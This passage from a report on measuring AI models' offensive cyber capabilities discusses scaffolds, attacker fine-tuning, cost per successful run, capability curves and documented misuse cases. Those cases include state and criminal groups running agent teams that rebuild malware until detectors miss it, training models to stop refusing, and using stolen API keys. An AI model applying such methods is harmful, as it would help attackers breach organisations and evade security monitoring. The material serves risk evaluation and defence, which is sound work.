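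On five of Anthropic's nine ranges, however, Sonnet 4.5 made no real progress without the specialised toolkit. Mythos Preview later succeeded on both of AISI's ranges, but it had some specialised software on at least one of them, so its success doesn't show how much a current model can do without help.

A toolkit can also hold a model back. When Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 with Incalmo on the university network, it found nothing, because Incalmo's fixed plan stalled while the agent was still gathering information. Strong attackers can adapt their tools to each target, but weaker ones have to use what is available. On an unfamiliar network, a capable model may do better with a plain command line than with an existing toolkit.

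### Fine-tuning by a well-funded attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, tested much more ambitious training than Wei and colleagues had tried. The study assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect suitable training data, has strong software for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That budget fits the leading cyber institutions at RAND's OC4 level, and the skills fit Zhang's Expert tier.

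Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this attacker using the company's best training methods. They first trained a version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing dangerous requests. To improve its cyber skills, they then trained it on 264 CTFs with a command line and a web browser. They blocked websites with solutions, used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level CTFs for the final test.

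After the training, the score on the professional CTFs rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below that of OpenAI's closed model o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on any of five cyber ranges without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original gpt-oss had never refused these cyber tasks, so training away refusals gained nothing. The trained model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general agent skills. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, having the model choose among several possible next steps, and picking the best of several attempts. None of these added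 more than four points.

OpenAI had an interest in a low score because it wanted to release the model, but it also described the limits of its work. The training data was fairly small and had no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffold was simple. Wallace and colleagues mention earlier research in which scaffolds that delegate work to several agents improved performance. An attacker with millions of dollars would surely try such a scaffold, so the study tested training much more thoroughly than it tested the full range of methods such an attacker could use.

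More recent studies found larger gains from fine-tuning. In *Pen-Strategist* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the CTF success rate of Qwen-3-14B, a small open-weight model, from 72.4% to 85.7%. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a team of seven (Li, W and colleagues) fine-tuned three open-weight models and raised their success on CyberGym, a test based on known software flaws, by an average of about 24 percentage points.

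These studies used different models and tests, so they don't prove Wallace and colleagues wrong about gpt-oss. But they do show that it's a mistake to treat OpenAI's 2025 result as a general rule, or to assume that useful cyber fine-tuning requires a large institution. The gain probably depends on how much relevant training the developer has already done and on how good the new data is. Fine-tuning still requires people who know how to train models, so it is out of reach for more attackers than most scaffolds are, at least until somebody shares the finished model.

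Attackers now also have better models to start from. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that attackers can also modify a closed model if the company lets customers fine-tune it.

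### Expert work and two open competitions

Several published scores proved far too low once another team worked on the agent. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two cases. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests, the original success rates were 5% on one class of memory flaws and 24% on a more advanced class. Google's Project Zero security team raised these to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. On InterCode CTF, the best published score was 40%, and another team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work. Part of that gain probably came from using a newer model, since the benchmark dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024.

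Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. They wanted to know whether outsiders could find capabilities that a single in-house team would miss, so in March 2025 they opened two hacking competitions to AI agents. About 400 teams registered for the first, which had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. More than 8,000 human teams registered for the second, which had 62 challenges.

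| Agent | Work on the agent | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours on a custom scaffold | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Off-the-shelf agent with a prompt for CTFs | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours, with existing agents and adjusted prompts | 19 of 20 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Scaffold from earlier research | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

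Palisade had set the difficulty of the first competition so that React&Plan would solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven agents solved all but one challenge, and the best finished in the top 5% of all registered teams. In-house testers had therefore underestimated the available AI systems, and switching to a popular coding agent would have corrected most of the error. The results are weak evidence of how much 500 hours of work adds over 17, because the challenges were too easy to distinguish between the best agents.

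CAI did four times as well as Palisade's Claude Code in the second competition, but this isn't a clean measure of expert skill either. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to connect to another machine, and Palisade hadn't set up its agents for that, which left only about 21 challenges they could reasonably solve. Anyone who read the logs would have spotted the problem, and fixing it might have taken a few hours. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later compared CAI with a properly connected Claude Code, CAI did worse, though with a different model and a tight spending limit.

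Much of the measured benefit of expert work seems to come from finding such basic faults. A competent criminal would find them too, because an agent that can't reach its target is useless to them. Evaluators who miss these faults are therefore mostly underestimating what attackers in general could do, rather than what only the strongest could do. These studies don't measure what the best hackers could add after months with a current model. Palisade's prizes didn't attract that kind of effort. Palisade invited nine security start-ups and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited took part.

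### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

If models need less help as they improve, attackers who can build good scaffolds should have less of an advantage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some evidence for this from SWE-bench. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. By late 2025, the gap was narrowing. But AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the tasks had become too easy, or developers had not yet built scaffolds suited to the newest models.

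*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled experiment, found no such general trend. It tested five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants that require steps such as searching and reading files. Before the tests, the researchers predicted that the choice of scaffold would change a model's score by at least 10 points and that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points. The second prediction held in part for the easier questions, but on the harder ones, Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained more from elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did.

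GAIA has nothing to do with hacking, but the pattern fits the cyber results. Sonnet 4.5 no longer needed Incalmo for the Equifax simulation, yet couldn't do without it on most of Anthropic's other ranges. GPT-5 gained nothing clear from ARTEMIS on CTFs but did much better with it on a large network. A stronger model can do without help on tasks that used to be hard, and a good scaffold then helps it with tasks that were previously out of reach. (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model partly because a leading one would have solved the easier tasks in any scaffold and hidden the differences.)

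The same scaffold can look useless or essential depending on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked across different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on one about using websites, where changing the scaffold could change which model seemed strongest. The study recommends testing each model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions vary. For offensive cyber tests, the best result across scaffolds matters more than the average, because an attacker can use whichever scaffold works.

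## What attackers can spend, and how fast expensive methods become cheap

Matching elicitation effort to each class of attacker makes sense only if weak attackers can't afford what strong ones use, and this remains true for as long as people rely on the test result. Token costs are the easiest to check, because attackers and evaluators can buy tokens at the same listed prices.

### What a run costs

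AISI and Irregular published their costs in their March 2026 study of larger token budgets. AISI's runs, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

An amateur at the bottom of RAND's scale has up to $1,000, enough for about 100 average AISI runs. A professional with $10,000 could buy 1,000 runs, and a crime syndicate with $1 million could buy 100,000. The table shows each attacker's chance of succeeding at least once if they spend everything on tokens, the runs are independent, and they can restart the target at will.

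| Success rate per run | Amateur, $1,000 | Professional, $10,000 | Syndicate, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | Nearly 100% |

So if a model solves a task once in 20 runs, the difference in these attackers' token budgets has little effect on whether they succeed. It matters when the model almost never solves the task or when each run is expensive. At $100 a run, the amateur can afford only ten attempts, and with the same 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success drops from 99% to 40%.

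Money also lets attackers go after more targets. An amateur with $1,000 can make one average run against each of 100 companies, while the syndicate can do the same to 100,000. Attacking more companies greatly increases the total harm but doesn't change the score on any one task.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports the cost of an attack in a realistic setting. Over two weeks, AISI staff had models search a staging copy of the institute's own research platform for weaknesses, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model used under £150 in tokens to find a five-step route to other users' data, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

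Skilled people were the scarcer resource. Having a coding agent review the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall, because only experienced engineers who knew the code could separate serious flaws from false alarms. An attacker can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, but the attempt may be detected. AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged an agent's repeated attempts to obtain credentials, although its basic alerting system raised no alerts.

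### Why cost per success falls and then rises

The price of a run says little about the price of an attack if most runs fail. Irregular therefore proposes using cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of successes. For a token budget B, the expected value is

$$C(B) = \frac{\text{average cost of an attempt with budget } B}{\text{probability of success within } B}$$

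In this made-up example of a hard task, tokens cost 20 cents per million, about what AISI's average run would imply if it used its whole budget. For simplicity, every attempt uses all its tokens.

| Token budget | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 20 million | $4 | 15% | $27 |
| 50 million | $10 | 25% | $40 |
| 100 million | $20 | 27% | $74 |

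With a very small budget, nearly every attempt ends before the agent makes much progress, so the cost of each success includes the cost of many failures. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, and the cost per success falls. Past some point, in most attempts still running, the agent has already made a fatal mistake or reached a problem it can't solve, so extra tokens mainly make failures more expensive. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

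AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point of this curve to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. Finding that point is a good way to estimate what an attack costs, but reaching it is a poor reason to stop a safety test. In the example, testers who stopped at 20 million tokens would report a 15% success rate for a model that can reach at least 27%.

An attacker's best token budget depends on the goal. A criminal who will accept any victim should stop near the budget with the lowest expected cost per successful attack, then move on to the next company. A spy who needs one particular network should keep spending as long as it raises the chance of success. A scale based on wealth misses this difference, since two equally rich attackers may have good reason to choose different budgets.

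### A study of capability per dollar

Kassianik and colleagues argue that evaluators rely too much on peak scores. A company's security team pays for every reasoning step, search and outside lookup, so it can't use a score achieved on a very generous budget to decide which agent is worth using. The researchers accept that peak tests track abilities attackers can use, but they also want results at fixed cost limits.

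They report a cost of $1.16 per solved CTF challenge for GPT-5.5 on Cybench, but that figure divides the cost of three rounds of testing by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Dividing by the successes from all three rounds, as Irregular's definition requires, gives only 39 cents. The table applies the same correction to two other models.

| Model | Spending cap per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
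|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $0.34 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $1.06 |

The higher cap gave DeepSeek v4 Flash about 12 more successes in 117 attempts. Each additional success cost roughly $1.50, more than four times the average cost per success under the lower cap, so its cost per success was already rising.

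Such differences matter to a security team that runs thousands of investigations, but not to someone attacking a single target. Even the amateur with $1,000 could afford more than 470 attempts at the $2.10 cap. The study is good evidence for limiting costs when buyers choose a defensive agent or when a test represents a criminal business working through a long list of victims, but not when a test represents one determined attacker. Its cost figures exclude infrastructure and human review time. Cybench has also been public since 2024, so the models may have seen some solutions in training.

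Access to a model can matter far more than money. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Cybench rose from 9.4%, when it refused most of the tasks, to 87.2% after the researchers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's Trusted Verification. The two runs were about two weeks apart, so other things may have changed too, but no budget increase in the study had as large an effect. An attacker who takes over a verified account might gain more than one who triples the token budget.

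### What attacks cost without AI

Before AI agents, a serious attack mostly required paying for skilled people. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI is a steep fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive. To identify these stages, the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, picked 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage and the Equifax breach. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what a colleague of median skill would need to repeat them without AI. The researchers converted working time into money at $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

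| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (building the malware or exploit) | 9 | $206,700 |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 4 | $15,800 |
| Exploitation (using the flaw to break in) | 4 | $19,300 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | $8,300 |
| Command and control (steering infected machines remotely) | 3 | $17,300 |
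| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 5 | $525,000, or $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack |

At that salary, the weaponization figure would pay for about five months of one expert's work, and it is more than 20 times the budget of RAND's lone professional. If agents can do most of this work for the price of tokens, that removes one of the largest barriers keeping a lone professional from doing what a crime syndicate can do. Heelan's exploit-writing agents suggest that this has begun.

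The ranking of the phases is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and the dollar amounts are based on Google salaries, which few criminals earn. The experts also received detailed descriptions of what the original attackers did, so their estimates leave out most of the work of planning the attack. The survey covered costs without AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI saves. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved only 11 of 50 tasks, and they expected the sharp fall in costs to come with later models.

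### What attackers have built around models

Reports on real attacks show how much of this effort attackers make. In October 2025 the published cases were still fairly simple. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT as an assistant in writing and refining parts of their malware. In another case OpenAI (2025) published that month, a group whose targets matched Chinese intelligence interests also used it as an assistant, for phishing and scripts.

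Attackers were much more ambitious in the 2026 cases. The table separates what investigators observed from what they inferred. It draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

| Attacker | Observed | Inferred | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Agents that checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did; over 20 organisations targeted | Link to the Russian state, from language, methods and choice of targets | Anthropic |
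| Chinese-speaking spies, two of them undergraduates | Agents that searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote exploits and tried them on lab copies | The operators' location; how many of the dozen or more flaws one workflow reported in a month are real | Anthropic |
| North Korean group APT45 | Thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits | How much this added to the group's arsenal | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
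| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | One operator's ten rented servers, which searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys | Membership of the collective | Anthropic |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | A script that used an unknown flaw to get past two-factor login | The AI's part in it, from textbook-like code and an invented severity score | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
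| A French-speaking hacktivist | A new WordPress exploit, a set of cooperating agents and a search engine for leaked personal data; access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Motive, from the choice of political targets | Anthropic |

The spies seem to have put more work into staying hidden and finding flaws nobody else knew about, while the criminals focused on attacking many targets. One Russian-speaking criminal found an attack that worked on an AI company and repeated it against about thirty others in four days. But the two groups' agents look much alike. In both, a lead agent assigns jobs to other agents, and the system stores its findings for the next session.

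The hacktivist and a criminal group used free, public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, and a suspected Chinese state-linked group used two others, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm. Anthropic goes too far in concluding that attackers now differ mainly in intent and no longer in sophistication, because the Russian-speaking group also had resources that a lone hacktivist with the same scaffold would lack. It had its own phone malware, and it had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to reach guests it was interested in.

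*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. A suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported in November 2025 scored highest. Its operators used no more attack techniques than some low-risk accounts, but they had connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools so that it could carry out most of an intrusion by itself.

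This is limited evidence that a scaffold matters more than an attacker's own hacking skill. Claude graded each account's sophistication from its prompts and tool use, and a skilled attacker's prompts may not reveal much. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Most of these people weren't running autonomous attacks. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

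Attackers' finances are also a poor guide to how many tokens they can use. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, codes that let software use someone's paid AI account. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. State-linked groups avoid paying too. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Chinese group that pooled several AI accounts, and another that tried to use a script to register premium accounts and cancel them immediately. An evaluator who gives the amateur tier $1,000 of tokens may therefore set the limit too low.

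### Attackers whom AI companies don't see

AI companies can study only the attackers they catch on their own services. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that his team gets "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model, because they use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may switch models between stages of their work. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that its cases probably reflect patterns across all frontier models. That is plausible for other companies' hosted services, but much less certain for open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers, where no provider is watching.

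The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose such models to avoid monitoring. Fine-tuning, the method that needs the most skill, would then mostly go unmonitored.

The missing cases probably make attackers look more alike than they are. Anthropic says it published its most notable cases, so the amateurs in its report are probably unusually capable. The state-linked groups in the report were caught using a monitored service, so they may be among the less careful. Published cases also rarely include what an attack cost or how long the tools took to build. They show that one person can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations, but not how much the best-funded groups have invested in elicitation.

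### How quickly methods spread

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made two forecasts that can now be compared with events. *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024) forecast that criminal and commercial markets would make AI-enabled attack tools widely available from 2025. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) forecast that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. The NCSC expected other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models, and skilled criminals to sell AI tools to novices as a service.

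The forecast about markets has held up well. The expected lead for states is harder to judge, since states may be doing things nobody has detected, but other attackers have caught up with the publicly known methods. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported the first use of new AI-enabled malware in active operations, and Anthropic reported the espionage campaign built around Claude Code. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described mainly productivity gains for the last quarter of 2025. By spring 2026, the lone hacktivist was running a similar operation, and in September Anthropic wrote that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

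That suggests a lag of about half a year between the first public report of a state-linked group's method and its use by one person. This is a rough figure from two cases, and the hacktivist may have developed the method independently. But AISI similarly estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In June 2026, the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, predicted that the advanced hacking abilities of leading models would become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. Their statement doesn't cite the intelligence behind this prediction. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from the Australian member of the alliance, warns that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

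Methods spread through published scaffolds and also through expert knowledge packaged for a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found some attackers experimenting with a free add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. Stronger models then make some of these aids unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did not need the Incalmo toolkit in the Equifax simulation.

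The market for ready-made access is less dependable. One group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Amateurs who buy from criminals may get much less than they paid for.

Falling costs also narrow the gap. If the cost of a successful attack halves every h months, the time until an attacker with a smaller budget can afford it is

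$$t = h \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{current cost}}{\text{smaller budget}}\right)$$

If an attack costs $10,000 today and the cost halves every six months, the amateur with $1,000 can afford it in about 20 months. If the cost halves every year, it takes about 40 months. At the faster rate, an attack that costs $1 million comes within the professional's $10,000 budget after about 40 months. Nobody has measured this halving time for whole attacks, and it depends on more than token prices. McFadyen and colleagues found that the number of tokens written per solved CTF fell by about three-quarters, which amounts to two halvings on its own. A matched test of an open-weight model, which attackers can keep for years, should therefore use the budget the attacker will effectively have later.

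### What stays scarce

Knowledge of a particular target doesn't spread like this. The Russian-speaking group stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart to learn about its components, its suppliers and an unannounced product. No public tool contains that kind of information. Agents can collect and sort it faster, but an attacker still needs access to the target's systems and has to know what is worth looking for.

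Working exploits for unknown flaws also spread slowly. Their owners have a reason to keep them private, because the software's maker is likely to notice and fix the flaw once many people use the exploit. The Chinese-speaking group kept its agents' exploits in a private collection. But agents make new exploits easier to find. The hacktivist developed and debugged the WordPress exploit with Claude in a single session.

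That was possible partly because anyone can install WordPress and practise on it. The Chinese-speaking group had to obtain, decrypt and unpack the software of security appliances before its agents could study it. A company's internal network is harder still to copy. AISI could test on a close replica of its own platform, but an outsider would have to guess how the parts fit together. So a strong attacker's advantage depends on the target, and is small for common free software. To represent different attackers, evaluators could give the agent a good public scaffold and enough tokens for many runs in every case, then vary what it knows about the target and whether it can practise on a copy.

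Keeping a long operation running used to require a staff. The Chinese-speaking group had thirteen agents that collected documents on a schedule, and its system saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so work could continue while the operators were away. Staying inside a well-monitored network for months without being noticed remains difficult, but many criminals don't need to do that. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

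For now, the newest models are also hard for attackers to get. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period it covered, and the criminal who attacked some thirty AI companies tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. But attackers may only have to wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability. A state agency that stole a leading model's weights could use those months to attack targets that weaker models can't yet break into.

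## Reporting a curve of capability against effort

Attackers' budgets and tools can change within months, so a test matched to one budget soon goes out of date. A test at maximum effort avoids guessing the budget, but it gives no information about attackers with smaller budgets. A third view is that evaluators should measure a model across a wide range of effort and publish a capability curve, which plots performance against effort, usually in tokens or money. Readers can then find the point that fits the attacker they are worried about.

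AISI has made the fullest case for reporting a curve. It argues that a single score hides how much compute the testers allowed, which makes comparisons between models unequal and can lead officials to underestimate the risk. A curve also stays useful when token prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times as many, so evaluators can read each attacker's result from a point ten times further along the axis without repeating the test. McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators need both the high end of the curve, which indicates what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and the low end, which indicates how much of that capability is within reach of attackers with few resources.

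### What the curve costs and how to read it

Plotting scores against token budget adds almost nothing to the cost of a large test, because evaluators can calculate the scores at smaller budgets from the same runs. A team that has already paid for 50 million tokens per attempt therefore has little reason to publish only the score at the full budget.

METR (2026) points out that this shortcut works only if the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may spend the first few million exploring, so the low end of the curve could understate what a criminal would get by telling the agent to be quick. METR would ideally tell agents their budget, but it is unclear how much difference this makes. A few separate runs with small budgets would be an inexpensive check of the low end of the curve.

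At the high end, the problem is that curves often rest on few runs. In AISI's April 2026 results for The Last Ones, the curves for three of the models average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five runs up to 100 million. These curves are therefore least certain at the budgets that matter for the wealthiest attackers.

Effort can be plotted in tokens or dollars, but the price of a token varies widely between models. At the developers' list prices, AISI found that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. An axis in dollars makes it easier to place each attacker on the curve, but it goes out of date when prices change, so evaluators should publish the token counts as well.

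A curve for single attempts also shouldn't be read at an attacker's whole budget, because the attacker can split that budget across many attempts. An amateur with $1,000 may do better with dozens of small attempts than with one large one. How much better depends on whether the model's failures are partly due to chance, which an average doesn't show. AISI now reports reach (the share of tasks solved in at least two attempts) and reliability at each budget, which helps readers judge this.

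### An example with a threshold at 35%

Take AISI's illustrative model again, with a score of 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget, the score at a budget of B million tokens is

$$S(B) = 5 + 25 \times \frac{\log_2(B/2)}{\log_2 25} \approx 5 + 5.4\,\log_2(B/2)$$

Suppose that a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 35%.

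| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | AISI's illustration |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Read off the line between the two given points |
| 50 million | 30% | AISI's illustration |
| 95 million | 35% | Extrapolated |
| 200 million | 41% | Extrapolated |

A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would report a score of half the threshold, and the model would look safe. It would still pass at 50 million. The whole curve, however, shows that the score was rising by more than five points per doubling when the test ended. Extrapolated, it reaches the 35% threshold at about 95 million tokens, less than one doubling later. At Opus 4.6's price, an attempt of that length would cost about $80, so an amateur with $1,000 could afford 12.

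The last two rows of the table are guesses about budgets nobody tested, so they don't prove that the model crosses the threshold. Small measurement errors change them a lot. The line would reach 35% at about 160 million tokens if the true score at 50 million were 27%, but at 63 million if it were 33%. The gains could also start to shrink. If each doubling beyond 50 million added half as much as the one before, the model would score 34% at 200 million tokens and need about 700 million to reach 35%. The line also can't be right below about 1 million tokens, where it gives a negative success rate.

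The sensible response is to extend the test. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, a 30% success rate leaves about 250 failed attempts. Running them again with 100 million tokens each would cost at most about $21,000 at Opus 4.6's price. That is a small sum for a decision about releasing a leading model, and it would let testers measure the curve's shape at higher effort instead of arguing about it.

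### Why a ceiling is hard to recognise

A curve that is still rising when the test ends gives only a lower bound on a model's maximum capability. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two of AISI's ranges, found log-linear gains and no plateau between 10 million and 100 million tokens, so its results can't show how far those models would have got with a billion. A budget that large is no longer unreasonable. MirrorCode is a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

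The test set-up may cause a flat curve, so the result is less conclusive than it seems. McFadyen and colleagues list turn caps, timeouts and poor handling of the context window among the possible causes. If an agent uses 50,000 tokens per turn and the software stops it after 100 turns, it can't use more than 5 million tokens, so its curve will be flat from there on, even if the stated budget is 50 million. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, some agents kept repeating one command, and the context window could also become a limit when the scaffold had no way to shorten the agent's memory. In both cases, a better scaffold might have made the curve rise again.

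The test may also have run out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came close to 100% on the longest of AISI's narrow tasks, and the Astra models reached 100% on AISI's Zero Energy range, so their curves had little or no room to rise.

A flat curve well below 100% can have several explanations. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the curves alone can't show whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. The difference matters for judging attackers, who might hire a specialist to get the agent past one difficult step or use a better scaffold to help it stay organised.

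Evaluators can narrow down the cause by reporting why failed attempts ended. McFadyen and colleagues did this for their non-cyber tests. When models received feedback, 39% of failed attempts on the command-line tasks in TerminalBench had run out of tokens, compared with about 1% on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other SWE-Bench Pro failures ended because the test software stopped the model after it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. A larger token budget could help with many of the TerminalBench failures, but the SWE-Bench Pro failures probably need a new approach.

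*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended tasks improved with the number of tokens used. Past human contestants kept improving at an increasing rate, but the agents improved quickly at first and then more slowly, until a long run did worse than independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. A curve for single long runs can therefore flatten while an attacker who restarts the agent continues to make progress.

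### When to stop raising the budget

The most direct remedy is to increase effort until gains stop. Wei and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for both attempts and rounds, and they want evaluators to show that gains have stopped. Only two of the seven earlier evaluations they compared with their own had varied the number of rounds.

For cyber tasks, an evaluator following this rule may never be able to stop. METR notes that the score at a plateau is undefined if the curve doesn't flatten. The curve in the example gains about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, far above McFadyen and colleagues' one-point limit for a flat curve. A more practical rule would take into account the decision that depends on the test. If a model scores 10% and gains two points per doubling of tokens, reaching a threshold of 35% would take more than 12 doublings, or over 5,000 times the tokens. An evaluator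 could reasonably stop there, provided a turn cap or weak scaffold isn't causing the flat slope.

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, the budgets at which a model's reach (the number of tasks it can solve) stops rising. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 71 tasks with 10 million tokens, 46 with 25 million, and still 46 with 50 million. Its minimum informative budget would be about 25 million tokens, and a failure at 10 million would be weak evidence of what the model can do. Reach is a better guide here than the average score, because the average can keep rising when the model only becomes more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

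But reach can miss tasks that a model rarely solves. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has about an 8% chance of succeeding in at least two of five attempts. The evaluator will usually record that task as out of reach, although an attacker who can restart the target would need ten attempts on average to succeed. More attempts per task would reduce this problem but take proportionately more compute.

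Testers also have to pay for large runs before they know which budget is enough. They can use AISI's data on human task times to choose a starting budget. The minimum number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a 20-hour task should need 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Individual tasks vary widely around this pattern, which may change as models improve.

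Reusing last year's budget isn't safe either. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, finds that performance flattened at some number of tokens in every release period it covers, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. This supports looking for the point where more tokens stop helping, as long as evaluators repeat the search for each generation of models.

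### Forecasting expensive runs from inexpensive ones

If evaluators could predict a model's score at 50 million tokens from runs of 1 million, they could run many more tests. AISI and Irregular have suggested extrapolating from the part of the curve that evaluators can measure. How far the extrapolation holds depends on why the curve is so often a straight line.

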